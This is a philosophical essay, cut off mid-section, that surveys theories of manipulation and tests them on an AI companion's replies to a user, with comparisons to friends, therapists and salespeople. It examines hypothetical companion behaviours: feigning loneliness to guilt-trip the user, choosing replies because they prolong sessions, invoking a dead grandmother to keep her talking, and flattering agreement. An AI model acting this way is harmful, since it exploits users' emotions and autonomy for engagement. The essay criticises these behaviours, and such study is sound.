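The subway story doesn't answer Sarah Buss's argument, because her argument doesn't rest on inevitability. One reply in the encyclopedia's entry is that her standard for autonomy is too low. People with false beliefs about how to reach their goals may keep their values and powers of reasoning, but they are less able to achieve what they have chosen. Pressure short of coercion might also reduce autonomy.

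Martin and Strudler illustrate the point about false beliefs with a story by Kierkegaard that Sarah Buss also discusses. Johannes makes Cordelia fall in love with him by deceiving her about his feelings and plans, then abandons her. Cordelia believes she has committed herself freely. Martin and Strudler disagree, because the man she chose doesn't exist. In their view, the deeper a person's mistake about the facts behind a choice, the less the choice expresses her autonomy, unless the mistake is her own fault or part of a reasonable gamble. Columbus, for example, knew he might be wrong about India and took the risk. Cordelia thought she was gambling on love, but Johannes's deception kept her from knowing what risk she was taking. Because she trusted him, she let him determine what she believed about the facts her choice depended on, and he used that trust against her.

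This is a good reply when the target has false beliefs, but a weaker one for guilt trips. If Lena knows that software doesn't get lonely, Reply C hasn't deceived her, although she may still feel its pull. A critic could say that this pull reduces her autonomy. But Ana also exerts a pull when she says she'll be disappointed if Lena cancels, so the critic needs a standard that rules out Reply C but not Ana's remark.

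Critics of the second part of the argument concede that an autonomous person might welcome some manipulation, but deny that such manipulation is wrong. Martin and Strudler try to identify which deceptions are acceptable. In one of their examples, a friend invents a story to get a woman's husband to the airport so that she can surprise him when she comes home from military service in Iraq. The friend acts for the husband's sake, isn't trying to correct a defect in him, and gives him a pleasure he could get only through the deception. Martin and Strudler say much the same of Beatrice and Benedick in Shakespeare's *Much Ado About Nothing*, whose friends trick them into admitting their love. Both are willing players who bluff each other throughout. Johannes fails this test because he plans to deny Cordelia the love he has led her to expect.

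Courtship is a disputed example. *Sexual liberalism and seduction* appeals to autonomy to argue that some seduction is always presumptively immoral, even when it involves no force, fraud or exploitation of someone's desperate circumstances. In *Ethical Seduction*, Tillman holds that seduction is neither good nor bad in itself, and that indirect, non-rational appeals to a person's latent desires are among the things that can make it good.

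Manipulation can also support a person's autonomy. In another of the encyclopedia's cases, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, so Irving manipulates her into sticking to her decision. He seems to be helping her do what she chose, yet it would have been better if he had found another way. Those who think manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy can answer that Irving briefly reduces Tonya's autonomy while protecting it in the long run, which would mean that a person can be wronged even if they end up freer.

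Greenspan relies less on autonomy and traces the problem with manipulation to unfair terms of social exchange. Fair terms would vary with the relationship, so Beatrice and Benedick could accept tricks that a patient shouldn't have to accept from a doctor. On this view, Lena can't complain merely because a companion noticed how she felt or changed her mood or tastes, since Ana does all of this too. She could still complain about how it changed her, for instance if it used guilt or relied on terms that she didn't understand and would have refused.

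## Where persuasion ends and manipulation begins

Lena might object that her companion made her feel guilty, which she noticed, or that it chose its words by a standard she never saw. Philosophers tend to build a theory of manipulation around one of these complaints and then have trouble explaining the other. They do agree about some clear cases, such as Iago in Shakespeare's *Othello*, who uses lies and hints to convince Othello that his wife is unfaithful. They test a definition by looking for an influence that it wrongly excludes or includes.

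### Hidden influence

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Susser and colleagues call manipulation "hidden" in the sense that the target isn't aware of the influence and couldn't easily become aware of it. This separates manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion, since people have to follow an argument or notice a threat for it to work on them. The definition covers both misdirection and wording a choice so that one option looks better than it is. It also suggests how manipulation could reduce autonomy, because people can't think critically about an influence they haven't noticed.

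Guilt trips are the usual counterexample to the claim that manipulation must be hidden. Barnhill, in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, imagines Janice, who has booked a holiday in Brazil. Her father, Mike, thinks she should save her money, but all weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear. Janice feels guilty and cancels. She may fully understand what Mike is doing and still give in. Nagging is even harder to describe as hidden, because a child who nags for an ice cream wants the parents to notice.

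According to Werner's (2024) summary in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, Susser and colleagues reply that influence people can see is either coercion or persuasion, though perhaps persuasion by bad reasons. On this view, Mike gave Janice a bad reason and she acted on it. The reply is consistent, but it implies that an open guilt trip never manipulates anyone, which isn't how most people use the word. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, point out that people often complain about advertisements that are obviously manipulative. If manipulation were hidden by definition, those people would be confused about what manipulation is.

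Other defenders say that the manipulator's motive is hidden, even if the influence isn't. That is true of Mike, who keeps quiet about the money, but not of a teenager who nags for a new phone and plainly wants one. Jongepier and Klenk also consider whether people might know in a general way that an app manipulates them but lose sight of it while they are absorbed. This could well happen with a companion app, but the definition still fails because the teenager's parents aren't absorbed in anything. Barnhill thinks that hiding an influence makes it more likely to succeed, so manipulators often do it, but they don't have to.

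### Trickery

In a 1996 article, Noggle compared a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant to the situation, desires should follow what the person thinks she has reason to do, and emotions should draw her attention to what matters most. For Noggle, someone acts manipulatively by trying to move a lever away from its ideal setting. This extends the idea of a trick beyond false beliefs. Iago gives Othello false beliefs but also a jealousy that the facts don't support, and Mike makes Janice feel more guilt than a holiday warrants.

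Barnhill defends a version of this account and uses two cases to show how much it can explain. In one, someone selling a house bakes cookies before a viewing so that the smell will make visitors keener to buy. In the other, a bakery puts its cookies by an open window to draw people in. Both rely on the same response to the same smell, but Barnhill thinks only the house seller is manipulating anyone, because a pleasant smell is a good reason to buy a cookie and a poor reason to buy a house.

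Barnhill adds a condition about self-interest. Suppose an adviser convinces a president to start a war by explaining that it would help him win re-election. The president's desires then fall short of any decent ideal, but it seems odd to say that the adviser has manipulated him, because the president has only learned what would benefit him. Barnhill therefore counts an influence as manipulation only if it makes people fall short of ideals in ways that typically aren't in their interest, or probably aren't on this occasion. Because of the word "typically", she can still count a nurse who flirts with a stubborn patient to get him to take his heart medicine. The nurse does him good, but letting a flirtation decide one's medical care isn't usually wise.

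The account also depends on whose ideals count. Noggle chose the influencer's, by analogy with lying, since whether people are lying depends on what they believe to be true. Werner objects with the hypothetical case of Egon, who sincerely thinks that other people are in their ideal condition when they serve him. Egon could deceive and bully everyone he meets without manipulating them, because he never moves them away from what he considers ideal. An objective standard would count Egon as a manipulator, but people often disagree about how much anger or worry a situation deserves. The choice matters for AI companions because, if the software has no view about how Lena ought to feel, nobody can judge it by its own ideals. They would have to judge it by Lena's ideals or by a standard independent of both.

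Some manipulation seems to involve no trick. In an example from Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Carola's husband Mark, a terrible cook, threatens to hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he has made. If he means it, Carola believes nothing false, and her alarm is reasonable. Nagging needn't create false beliefs either. One reply in the encyclopedia is that nagging can wear people down until they form an intention against their considered values, which would be a faulty state of mind even if nobody fooled them. But this reply may not cover Carola, who could be thinking clearly when she decides to eat.

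### Interference with reasons

Many philosophers have said that manipulation bypasses or undermines reason. Literally bypassing reason would require something like hypnosis, so most guilt trips and flattery wouldn't count, because the target still thinks about what to do. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) argues that manipulation doesn't even have to undermine reason.

In one of Gorin's cases, a man plans to tell a friend an outrageous lie and spends two months giving her sensible advice and sound arguments to win her trust. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Gorin thinks he was manipulating her throughout, even though he helped her form true beliefs and make good choices. In another case, a presidential candidate cares only about global warming but campaigns on whatever policies poll best, and argues for them well. Gorin thinks she has manipulated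 the people who vote for her, even if those policies are the right ones and give them good reason to support her.

According to Gorin, manipulators care whether a reason works on someone, not whether it is good, so they will use a good reason whenever it works better than a bad one. The encyclopedia quotes his later definition of manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons".

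A defender of the trickery account could answer that the friend does have a false belief, because she thinks the man is helping her for her own sake. That seems right, but it places the fault in his motive rather than in what he told her. Klenk considers a similar answer for a politician who makes good arguments about the environment without caring about it, which is that the politician leads voters to break a rule against acting on insincere influence. Klenk replies that this comes close to defining manipulation as getting people to break a rule against being manipulated.

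Massimo Renzo's 2025 account, set out in the encyclopedia, still links manipulation to bad reasoning. Manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to the reasons they have. As a result, people either fail to do what they have reason to do or do it for the wrong reason. On this account, the manipulator needs the target to deliberate and exploits the result, so manipulation doesn't switch off the target's judgement.

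The main difficulty is deciding which reasons count. Gorin describes a doctor whose patient, Ms Jackson, is ninety, has perhaps six months to live and wants every treatment available. The doctor has already decided not to give her an expensive treatment that could help someone else. To avoid hurting her, he tells her that 10% of patients don't survive it, instead of saying that 90% do, and she decides against it. She had good reason to want the treatment by her own values, but she may have had good reason to decline it if other patients' needs also count.

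Renzo can handle this case, because the wording of a statistic is a bad reason to decline by either standard. Reply D, "Stay a bit, you sound worn out", is harder because it offers a reason that is good by one standard and weak by another. Tiredness is a good reason for Lena to stay in if her comfort this evening matters more than her friendship with Ana, and a weaker one if the friendship matters more.

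### Pressure, and attempts to join it to trickery

Carola's lunch and the teenager's phone suggest instead that manipulation is pressure too weak to be coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King defended this view in a 1986 book on informed consent. The encyclopedia quotes their example of a patient who isn't convinced that he needs a drug but takes it because his doctor will be upset if he doesn't. Refusing would be awkward but not overwhelmingly hard. On this account, manipulation lies on a scale between rational persuasion, which applies no pressure, and coercion, which applies the most.

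Describing manipulation as pressure covers nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail, which are hard to explain on the other accounts. It leaves out Iago, who never presses Othello to do anything. Most philosophers who describe manipulation this way accept that gap, since they claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation. But some pressure doesn't seem manipulative. In another of Barnhill's cases, two shoppers at a clearance sale grab the same coat, and one glares at the other and says, "Let it go, or you'll be sorry!" The other shopper doesn't expect violence but lets go. Barnhill calls this intimidation and thinks it is different from manipulation.

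The philosopher Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978 that pressure is manipulative when it plays on a supposed weakness. In his example, a wife seduces her husband into staying home from his weekly poker game. He accuses her of manipulating him, and she readily admits it. The proposal fits the wife's behaviour well, but it doesn't clearly exclude the coat example, because timidity is a weakness too.

Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure would cover most of the examples, but it wouldn't explain why people use one word for both. Greenspan has suggested that manipulation is partly coercion and partly deception, but this doesn't fit peer pressure that involves no deception, or misdirection that involves no pressure.

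In *Manipulation* (2025), Noggle concludes that trickery and pressure both work by inducing a mistake. A trick leads someone to adopt a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. Pressure leads someone to act against their better judgement, which philosophers call akrasia, or weakness of will. For example, a parent who has decided against buying ice cream buys it to stop a child's whining.

The encyclopedia leaves open whether pressure works like this. Carola might reasonably judge that a bad lunch is better than an injured husband, in which case giving in is no mistake. Noggle's defenders could say that Mark has changed her situation without affecting how she thinks. In *Manipulation in Politics*, Noggle (2021) illustrates the distinction with another of Rudinow's stories. A psychiatric clinic refuses to admit a man named Smith, so he climbs a water tower and makes a scene until police officers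 bring him back and ask the clinic to keep him overnight. Smith has fooled the police but not the clinic's admitting officer, who takes him in because there is no longer a workable alternative.

It isn't clear that Mark belongs with the second kind of case. The encyclopedia says that a similar threat, to end a friendship, tampers with the target's mind at least as directly as Iago does when he leaves a handkerchief for Othello to find. Klenk avoids the problem by defining manipulation as influence by someone who is careless about whether it shows people their reasons. This definition raises questions about what software can be careless about.

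### A concept without a sharp edge

After so many counterexamples, some philosophers doubt that manipulation can be defined. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that the word is connected to many features, including deceptiveness, shrewdness and playing on non-rational impulses, but that none of them is necessary or sufficient. According to the encyclopedia, *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen 2025) treats manipulation as a cluster concept, meaning that cases count as manipulation by resembling clear examples to a greater or lesser degree.

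Cohen holds that people see an influence as manipulation when it seems apt to say that someone is operating another person like a mechanism. This seems more apt when the influence has more of certain features, such as getting into the target's head, exploiting psychological weaknesses, being hard to see through, having effects the target doesn't want, and departing from what people would expect in the situation. Because several of these features come in degrees, the account explains why Iago is a clear case of manipulation and why sensible people still disagree about flattery or a sad film.

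Part of the appeal of a theory that makes no single feature necessary is that counterexamples are hard to find. Barnhill jokes that she will retreat to Ackerman's view if her audience raises seventeen counterexamples to her own definition. But such a theory may also decide very little, since someone who wants to know whether Reply D is manipulation learns only that it is manipulative to some extent. Jongepier and Klenk add that if manipulative acts share no necessary element, no single moral reason can count against all of them.

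But vague concepts can still be useful. Jongepier and Klenk adapt a comparison from the philosopher Sophie Grace Chappell, who notes that nobody can say exactly what makes something a mountain, but geologists study mountains anyway. Similarly, investigators can use Cohen's list to decide which facts about a companion to look for, even if those facts don't settle whether it is manipulative.

### When an emotion fits the situation

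If every emotional appeal counted as manipulation, so would most of what AI companions say, including the comfort in Reply B, and a lot of ordinary moral argument. Asking someone to imagine how it would feel to be treated as they are treating others is an appeal to emotion, and usually a legitimate one. Jongepier and Klenk note that philosophers have long regarded some emotions as rational responses. Someone who is angry at an injustice, for example, is recognising that it is bad.

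Noggle's 1996 article, which Barnhill quotes, gives the example of someone who describes starving children in vivid detail to make the listener sad enough to take their suffering seriously. The listener may already know the facts, but the sadness helps her give them the weight they deserve. Noggle calls this a kind of counselling. An emotion can help a person see a reason, but only if the situation calls for that emotion.

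Barnhill makes the point with a second story about Janice and Mike. This time Janice has embezzled money from her employer. Mike spends the weekend telling her that what she did was wrong and that she should pay it back. She feels very guilty and returns the money. Mike uses guilt in both stories and is equally persistent. But Barnhill thinks he manipulates Janice only in the Brazil story, because stealing deserves guilt and booking a holiday doesn't.

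An emotion of the right kind can also be too strong. Gorin describes officials who want more power and spread frightening statements through the media before proposing a security law. The danger may be partly real, but very frightened people will give safety too much weight and overlook the law's other effects. Noggle's *Manipulation in Politics* discusses an American television advertisement from 1964 that showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion. A voice then hinted that the candidate Barry Goldwater was likely to start a nuclear war. Noggle finds nothing deceptive in the appeal to fear, though many people treat the advertisement as a textbook case of manipulation. Nuclear war certainly deserves fear, so whether the advertisement was manipulative seems to depend on how likely Goldwater was to start one.

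Real appeals are often partly fitting and partly not. Sunstein's *Manipulation* (a different book from Noggle's of the same title) gives the example of a father who wants his adult child to visit. He says that he raised the child for years, that it wasn't always fun, and that he may not live much longer. All of this could be true, and the child might have good reason to feel some obligation, but the father seems to be trying to cause as much guilt as he can. People who disagree about whether he is manipulative may really be disagreeing about how much the child owes him.

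This suggests a way to separate Reply C, "I'll be alone all evening if you go", from Ana's remark that she'll be disappointed if Lena cancels. Ana really would be disappointed, and a little guilt is a fitting response to letting down a friend. If the companion isn't lonely when Lena leaves, Lena has nothing to feel guilty about, though she may still feel guilty even if she knows this. But if Ana said that cancelling would ruin her whole week, when in fact she'd watch a film and forget about it, she would be inflating Lena's guilt much as Mike did.

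Comfort can also be the wrong response. Soothing Lena does no harm if she is low after a long week. But if she is low because she hasn't paid her rent, she has good reason to worry, and a companion that talks her out of it every evening could leave her worse off. Nothing in Reply B suggests this, but the companion would have to find out why she is low to determine whether comfort is the right response.

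Manipulation can involve an emotion that fits the situation. Klenk imagines a politician who makes sexist remarks to anger his opponents, because he expects the spectacle to win over undecided voters. The opponents' anger is reasonable, but he provokes it for his own gain. A companion could do something similar by mentioning Lena's late grandmother whenever she was about to close the app. Her sadness would be appropriate, but the companion would have chosen the moment more to prolong the session than to address her grief. The trickery account would have difficulty explaining what was wrong with this. Gorin's account would have less difficulty, because under it the reason for mentioning the grandmother matters.

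### What makes manipulation wrong

Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. In the encyclopedia's example, an interrogator manipulates a terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb, and most people would say he was right to. Some manipulation, such as misdirecting an opponent in sport or working on an audience's emotions in a play, may not need a justification at all. An account of what makes manipulation wrong therefore has to explain why it often needs a justification but sometimes doesn't.

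Harm is the most obvious explanation, and it clearly makes a case worse. If a companion talked Lena out of one evening with Ana, she might lose very little, but she would lose more if it did this every week. Harm can't be the whole explanation, because Barnhill's nurse benefits her patient and many people would still think she should have reasoned with him if she could. People who object to well-meant nudges also don't usually drop the objection when they learn that the nudges work.

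A second explanation of why manipulation is wrong is that it takes away the target's autonomy. Sarah Buss objects that the target still makes a choice. Renzo accepts this and argues that manipulation is wrong because it makes the target's ability to reason and act serve the manipulator's ends. Kant held that we must never treat people merely as means, and Renzo sees manipulation as an especially direct way of doing so because it uses the capacity that makes someone a person.

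Renzo's account doesn't condemn ordinary trade. A baker also profits from her customers' choices, but she can profit when they choose well, whereas a manipulator needs his target's response to reasons to go wrong in some way. Renzo extends the account to manipulation for the target's own good. When Irving manipulates Tonya so that she doesn't return to an abusive partner, he wants what she wants, but he still decides for her that she will achieve it.

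In *Evaluating Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) makes two independent objections to manipulation. The first is Kantian, that manipulation insults people's dignity and fails to respect their autonomy. The second concerns welfare, because a manipulator displaces the choices of the people whose lives are affected. Lena knows better than a product team what an evening with Ana is worth to her, so a system that bypasses that knowledge may steer her into a bad choice even if everyone involved means well.

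Noggle's 2025 theory has a simpler explanation of the wrong, which is that manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad. The objection in the encyclopedia is that this may not capture how manipulation feels to its victims. People often feel violated when they discover that a friend led them into an expensive mistake, whereas they would be annoyed with themselves if they had made it on their own.

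Sophie Gibert argued in 2023 that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong only because it infringes some other right. She calls this the Reductive View. It would explain why manipulation can seem acceptable in a negotiation or a game, where the tactic may not infringe any right of the other players. The encyclopedia raises two difficulties. Gibert has to identify an infringed right in every wrongful case, and she needs independent reasons to believe in those rights, or they will seem invented to save the theory. *Manipulation in Work and Play*, a direct reply to Gibert, also disputes her examples. People disagree about which tactics are acceptable in negotiation, games and legal advocacy, so her judgement that they are harmless won't convince everyone.

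Gibert's question is still worth asking about a companion. Lena may have a right to stop the company from using the sound of her voice for purposes she didn't agree to. If so, the company could wrong her by using it to choose Reply D, whether or not anyone calls that reply manipulation. If Reply C hasn't deceived her, it is harder to explain how it would violate her rights, because it isn't obvious that people have a right to leave a conversation without feeling guilty.

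In a 2022 chapter that the encyclopedia quotes, Barnhill says she thinks that for many purposes in applied ethics, agreeing on a definition of manipulation matters less than finding the feature of an influence that "sparks the charge of manipulation" and asking whether influence with that feature is objectionable. In Reply C, that feature is the display of a need the companion doesn't have. In Reply D, it is the use of session length to decide what a tired person hears. The company could defend or change either practice without first defining manipulation.

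### Verdicts on the four replies

We can still compare the accounts by what they imply about Lena's evening. In the table below, we assume that she really is tired, that seeing Ana usually helps her, and that the companion isn't lonely without her. We treat the company and its software together as the influencer, and leave aside whether manipulation requires anyone to intend the result.

| What manipulation is | A: "You told me seeing Ana usually helps" | B: Comfort only | C: "I'll be alone all evening if you go" | D: "Stay a bit, you sound worn out" |
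|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | No | No, because she can see the appeal to guilt | Yes, because she can't see how the company selected it |
| Trickery | No | No, if comfort fits her mood | Yes, the guilt has no basis | Unclear: it is true, but omits that seeing Ana helps |
| Interference with responding to reasons | No | No | Yes | Only if it makes her neglect reasons to go |
| Influence that doesn't track reasons | No, if offered because it is true | No, if offered because she needs it | Yes | Yes, because session length decided it |
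| Pressure short of coercion | No | No | Yes | Barely, because it is easy to refuse |
| An induced mistake | No | No | Yes, if baseless guilt or weakness of will moves her | Only if staying in is a mistake |
| A cluster of features | Hardly at all | Hardly at all | To a large extent | To some extent |

Reply A is not manipulative on any of the accounts, because it gives Lena a true and relevant reason and leaves her to weigh it. On Gorin's view, though, even this reply could be manipulative if the company used it only because it kept people subscribed. Reply C is manipulative on every account except the hidden-influence one, which excludes it for the same reason it excludes Mike's guilt trip. Susser and colleagues could still call it persuasion by a bad reason.

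The accounts disagree about Reply D because its wording is kind but it was not selected out of kindness. If we judge only the sentence and its effect on Lena, it is a mild, accurate remark that she can easily ignore. The most one could object is that it draws her attention to her tiredness and away from the companion's record that seeing Ana usually does her good. If we also consider how the reply was selected, we find that the company's tests favoured it because it lengthened sessions.

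Ana could say the same words on the phone, but if she thought a night out would do Lena more good than a rest, she would tell her to come. The company's tests would favour "Go, you'll feel better" only if that kept people in the app longer. Researchers could look for this difference without settling the definition of manipulation. They could compare tired users who need rest with tired users who have told the companion that going out helps them, and see whether it asks both groups to stay. If it does, tiredness may explain why the sentence works, but it doesn't explain why the companion used it.

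## How an AI companion differs from a friend, a therapist and a salesperson

A therapist could also tell Lena, "Stay a bit, you sound worn out", and so could a salesperson in a furniture shop. She would hear the words differently because she would expect the therapist to be thinking of her health and the salesperson to be trying to sell her a sofa. Friends, therapists and salespeople all read her mood and adapt to it. An AI companion differs from them in kind if it has a feature that nobody in these roles could have, and in degree if they have the feature to a lesser extent. Either way, the feature may matter for manipulation or for another worry, such as whether the relationship is worth having.

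### The terms of a relationship

Greenspan's view that manipulation sets unfair terms of exchange relies on such expectations. He thinks manipulators take more than their fair share of power over another person's choice, and compares this to price-fixing. But people often grant some of this power willingly. Students let a teacher hide doubts about a subject to interest them in it. Someone who is melancholy lets a friend steer the conversation towards happier things, which wouldn't work if the friend announced the plan. This permission has limits. Greenspan imagines Ulysses's crew mutinying after he trusted them and had himself tied to the mast to withstand the Sirens.

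Each human role allows different kinds of influence. As a friend, Ana may cheer Lena up without telling her that she's trying to. A therapist may stir up painful feelings that Ana would leave alone, but only for the sake of treatment. A salesperson may praise the sofa warmly, because Lena knows he profits if she buys it and can discount what he says. Philosophers disagree about how often selling becomes manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Robert Arrington, who argued that advertising very rarely manipulates its audience, and critics who think advertising that doesn't inform people can improperly tamper with their desires.

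It is less clear what the user of a companion has agreed to. Replika's slogan, quoted in *How to feel about emotionalized artificial intelligence?* (Weber-Guskar, 2021), was "always here to listen and to talk. Always on your side". That sounds like an offer of friendship, but the app also sold subscriptions. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that they cost $19.99 a month and that subscribers could choose whether their Replika was a friend, partner, spouse, sibling or mentor. Someone in Lena's position would be paying for a companion that presents itself as a friend. She could not tell from the friendly conversation or the subscription whether the companion may choose its words to keep her talking.

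Greenspan describes a boss who presents every unpleasant task as a favour, because he could have assigned a worse one. In another version, employees also have to talk as though they had volunteered. They may see what is happening, but they can't easily object when the terms aren't open to negotiation. A companion that presented longer sessions as concern for Lena would be similarly hard to object to, though she could complain without risking her job.

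What a user expects from an AI can also change during a conversation, even though the software stays the same. *The Code That Binds Us* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) describes a young person who is learning to code with an AI tutor and starts confiding in it. An article in Stuff considers a chatbot that insists on changing the subject after a user says they feel depressed. This would be a failure of care in a friend, but it might be reasonable in a tutor.

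Manzini and colleagues propose minimum terms for any relationship with an AI assistant, and leave people free to decide what else they want from it. They draw on four values from human relationships and pair each with a risk:

- **Benefit:** the assistant might harm the user directly, for instance through dangerous advice.
- **Flourishing:** constant agreement might limit the user's personal growth.
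- **Autonomy:** the assistant might exploit the user's emotional dependence.
- **Care:** the developer might let people come to rely on a service without committing itself to their needs.

Only the risk to autonomy is mainly about manipulation, so a companion could break the other terms without manipulating anyone. Manzini and colleagues acknowledge that human relationships may be the wrong model, since some people turn to an AI because they want something different. Those people still need to know the terms of the relationship.

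The table below compares the usual terms of the three human roles with those of a companion.

| | Friend | Therapist | Salesperson | AI companion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim in adapting | Lena's good, mixed with the friend's own | Lena's health, for a fee | A sale | Whatever the company trains or tests for |
| Exposure to hurt | High on both sides | Mostly on Lena's side | Low on both sides | High for Lena, probably none for the software |
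| Needs and refusal | Has needs and can say no | Limits hours and topics | Can refuse a deal | Has no known needs and refuses as its training and rules dictate |
| Experience of other people | A small circle | Clients, training and research | Many customers | Vast amounts of text and perhaps feedback from millions |
| Lena's knowledge of the motive | Usually good | Good | Good | Often poor |
| Who answers for harm | The friend | The therapist | The seller and the shop | The company |
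| Outside control | Slight | Professional rules | An employer's instructions | The company can alter or remove the companion |

### Whose ends steer the adaptation

Ana may urge Lena to come out partly because she doesn't want to drink alone. Most friends have mixed motives like this, so a companion that serves both Lena and a company differs from them only in degree in this respect. The nearest human counterpart is someone who sells cosmetics to her friends on commission. She may be fond of them and believe in the face cream, but they may still wonder whether she invited them for coffee to sell it. The companion's divided loyalty bears on manipulation more directly than any other feature, because it determines what the companion uses its reading of Lena's mood for.

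Weijers and Munn (2022), in *Human-AI friendship*, argue that an AI companion can be a friend. In their view, friendship requires only that both sides wish each other well and that their rewarding interactions clearly outweigh the rest. They don't think it requires feelings, because some people with depersonalisation disorder know that they love their families but can't feel it, and it would be wrong to say that these people can't be friends. Software can have a person's good among its goals, which Weijers and Munn consider functionally the same as a friend's good wishes. They conclude that many people are already friends with Replika.

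Their account does exclude a con artist who spends months in pleasant company with someone he plans to rob, because he doesn't wish his victim well, even if he feels sorry for them. A companion tuned for session length isn't a con artist, but it isn't clear that it wishes Lena well either. Weijers and Munn suggest that benefiting the user may be such a chatbot's main or only goal, but they offer little evidence of what Replika's company trains it to do. They point out that thousands of people keep using the app when they could stop, which suggests that they find it rewarding. However, people would also keep using an app that was just good at retaining them.

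Weijers and Munn also propose that positive ratings from users could count as the chatbot's rewarding interactions. The companion's side of the friendship would then consist partly of winning approval, and what wins approval can differ from Lena's considered interests. Their more convincing example is an imagined robot that looks after a child and pursues what is good for the child instead of doing whatever the child says. A companion built that way would have a better claim to be Lena's friend.

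Weijers and Munn respond to the objection that a programmed friend is like a person under orders to befriend us. They reply that genes and upbringing also program people to care about some things and not others. This is a good answer to worries about where the companion's goals came from, but it doesn't address who can later change those goals through a software update, a kind of control nobody has over Ana's genes.

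### A partner that can't be hurt

If Ana keeps giving Lena guilt trips, Lena may get angry or stop calling, and Ana will mind. Manzini and colleagues argue that an AI is invulnerable to such reactions because it has no feelings or will of its own. They assume that it isn't conscious, and if they are right, it differs from people in kind. A therapist is the closest human comparison, because therapists learn a client's fears while revealing few of their own, but a client can still hurt a therapist. The fear of losing a friend restrains people from manipulating each other, and software has no such fear. The company can still lose Lena's subscription, though, and a developer who expects complaints may train the companion to behave better.

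Some critics argue that a relationship can't be good if only one partner has feelings. Weber-Guskar tests this argument by considering healthy people who use an AI companion in addition to their human relationships, such as a woman who chats with Replika during a lockdown. Parents can have good relationships with infants, who don't yet return their feelings in kind, and people can enjoy the company of a parakeet. On this view, a user can't sensibly be glad that an AI companion is happy, but she can enjoy its jokes and compliments.

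Weber-Guskar concedes that much of what adults value in each other would be missing from a relationship with an AI companion, including the joy and fear that come from knowing a partner is free to leave. She also says that one-sided affection is acceptable as long as its object doesn't act directly against the person's interests. Lena's companion would fail this test if it used her affection to keep her away from Ana. Weber-Guskar sets manipulation aside, so her defence shows that a one-sided relationship can be worth having but doesn't show that any particular companion is safe.

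### A partner with no needs of its own

Ana has only so many free evenings, and an evening with Lena is one she can't spend with anyone else. In Religion Unplugged's *AI Companions Can Give Support, But Distort What A Relationship Really Is*, the philosopher Oluwaseun Damilola Sanwoolu argues that this sacrifice is part of what gives a friend's attention its meaning. In the film *Her*, a man learns that the AI he loves is talking to more than 8,000 others and says it loves more than 600 of them. He is shocked because he has been judging it by human limits. Sanwoolu concludes that an AI companion's attention means nothing because the companion gives up nothing to provide it.

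An AI companion's attention can still have value, just as a song can comfort Lena even though the singer recorded it for everyone. But a companion that answers at three in the morning hasn't put her ahead of anything else, so its answer can't show her that she matters to someone. This is a difference in kind, and it concerns the worth of the relationship more than manipulation. The nearest counterpart is a paid therapist, although even a therapist gives up an hour that could have gone to another client.

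A companion's lack of needs matters to the question of manipulation when it acts as if it had them, as in Reply C. Weijers and Munn report that some Replika users regularly check how their chatbots are feeling and try to support them. A user who enjoys this as a game loses little, but one who stays home for the chatbot's sake gives up an evening to meet a need it doesn't have.

Weber-Guskar also considers whether attachment to a machine makes people neglect others. She imagines a woman who can save either her robot dinosaur or a child from being hit by a car, and who saves the robot. Affection for the robot might change what the woman is inclined to do, Weber-Guskar argues, but she still ought to save the child. A more ordinary objection is that people waste their limited time and emotional energy on something that can't benefit from them. Weber-Guskar finds this regrettable in some cases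 but not morally wrong, because no one has a right to another person's affection and everyone may decide how to spend their own time.

The reply works well if Lena freely chooses to spend the evening with a machine. It is weaker if the company has used product tests to select the responses that make her stay, since it has then influenced how she spends her time. Ana might have no right to Lena's time, but Lena could still complain about that influence.

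### A listener who tends to agree

Close friends shape how people see themselves, and an AI companion can too. *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be* (Leuenberger, 2026) describes some advantages of talking to a companion. The conversation is entirely about the user, so it can prompt reflection as a diary does. People may find it easier to tell software about something embarrassing or traumatic, or to repeat a worry that a friend has heard many times. They can also try out a side of themselves they would be afraid to show other people, and may find they like it.

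However, a companion usually knows only what the user tells it. Ana has seen Lena be rude to a waiter and can ask Lena's sister what happened at Christmas. The companion has to rely on Lena's version and, because it is agreeable, may confirm it. Leuenberger worries most about users who are cruel to a companion. A person would protest or leave, but a companion may respond so mildly that the user comes to think the behaviour is acceptable.

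Flatterers have always given powerful people a similarly distorted picture of themselves, so this is a difference of degree. Manzini and colleagues add that a human flatterer could disagree, whereas an AI may agree because of how it works or because of a developer's decision. The companion might also agree because Lena is right, so agreement isn't always manipulation. The main worry is about her growth and self-knowledge, but manipulation also becomes a concern if a company keeps the companion agreeable because users reward it.

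Leuenberger suggests letting users adjust how agreeable a companion is. This would make that part of the relationship explicit, but the people who most need disagreement may be the least likely to choose it. Therapists don't leave that choice entirely to the client, and Manzini and colleagues suggest that developers could learn from how therapists combine friendliness with emotional distance.

### Learning from millions of people

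Ana knows a few dozen people well, while an experienced therapist may have seen hundreds of clients. The model behind a companion was trained on the writing of vast numbers of people, and its company may have feedback from millions of users. The difference is enormous, but it is one of degree. The nearest human counterpart is a call centre whose staff read from a script that the firm has tested on earlier callers. The script gives them sentences that usually work, even if they know nothing about the person on the line.

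This experience gives a companion more power to manipulate, but it can also make it more helpful. Therapists rely on research with thousands of patients, and most clients would be glad to know that. But that research measures whether patients get better, while a companion's tests may measure whether users stay. Because a companion has so many users, a single decision can also affect a great many relationships. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (Lange, 2026) describes how Character.AI tightened its content filters without notice in 2023 and 2024. Characters that people had talked to for months became evasive across millions of ongoing conversations.

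### Knowing when and why it adapts

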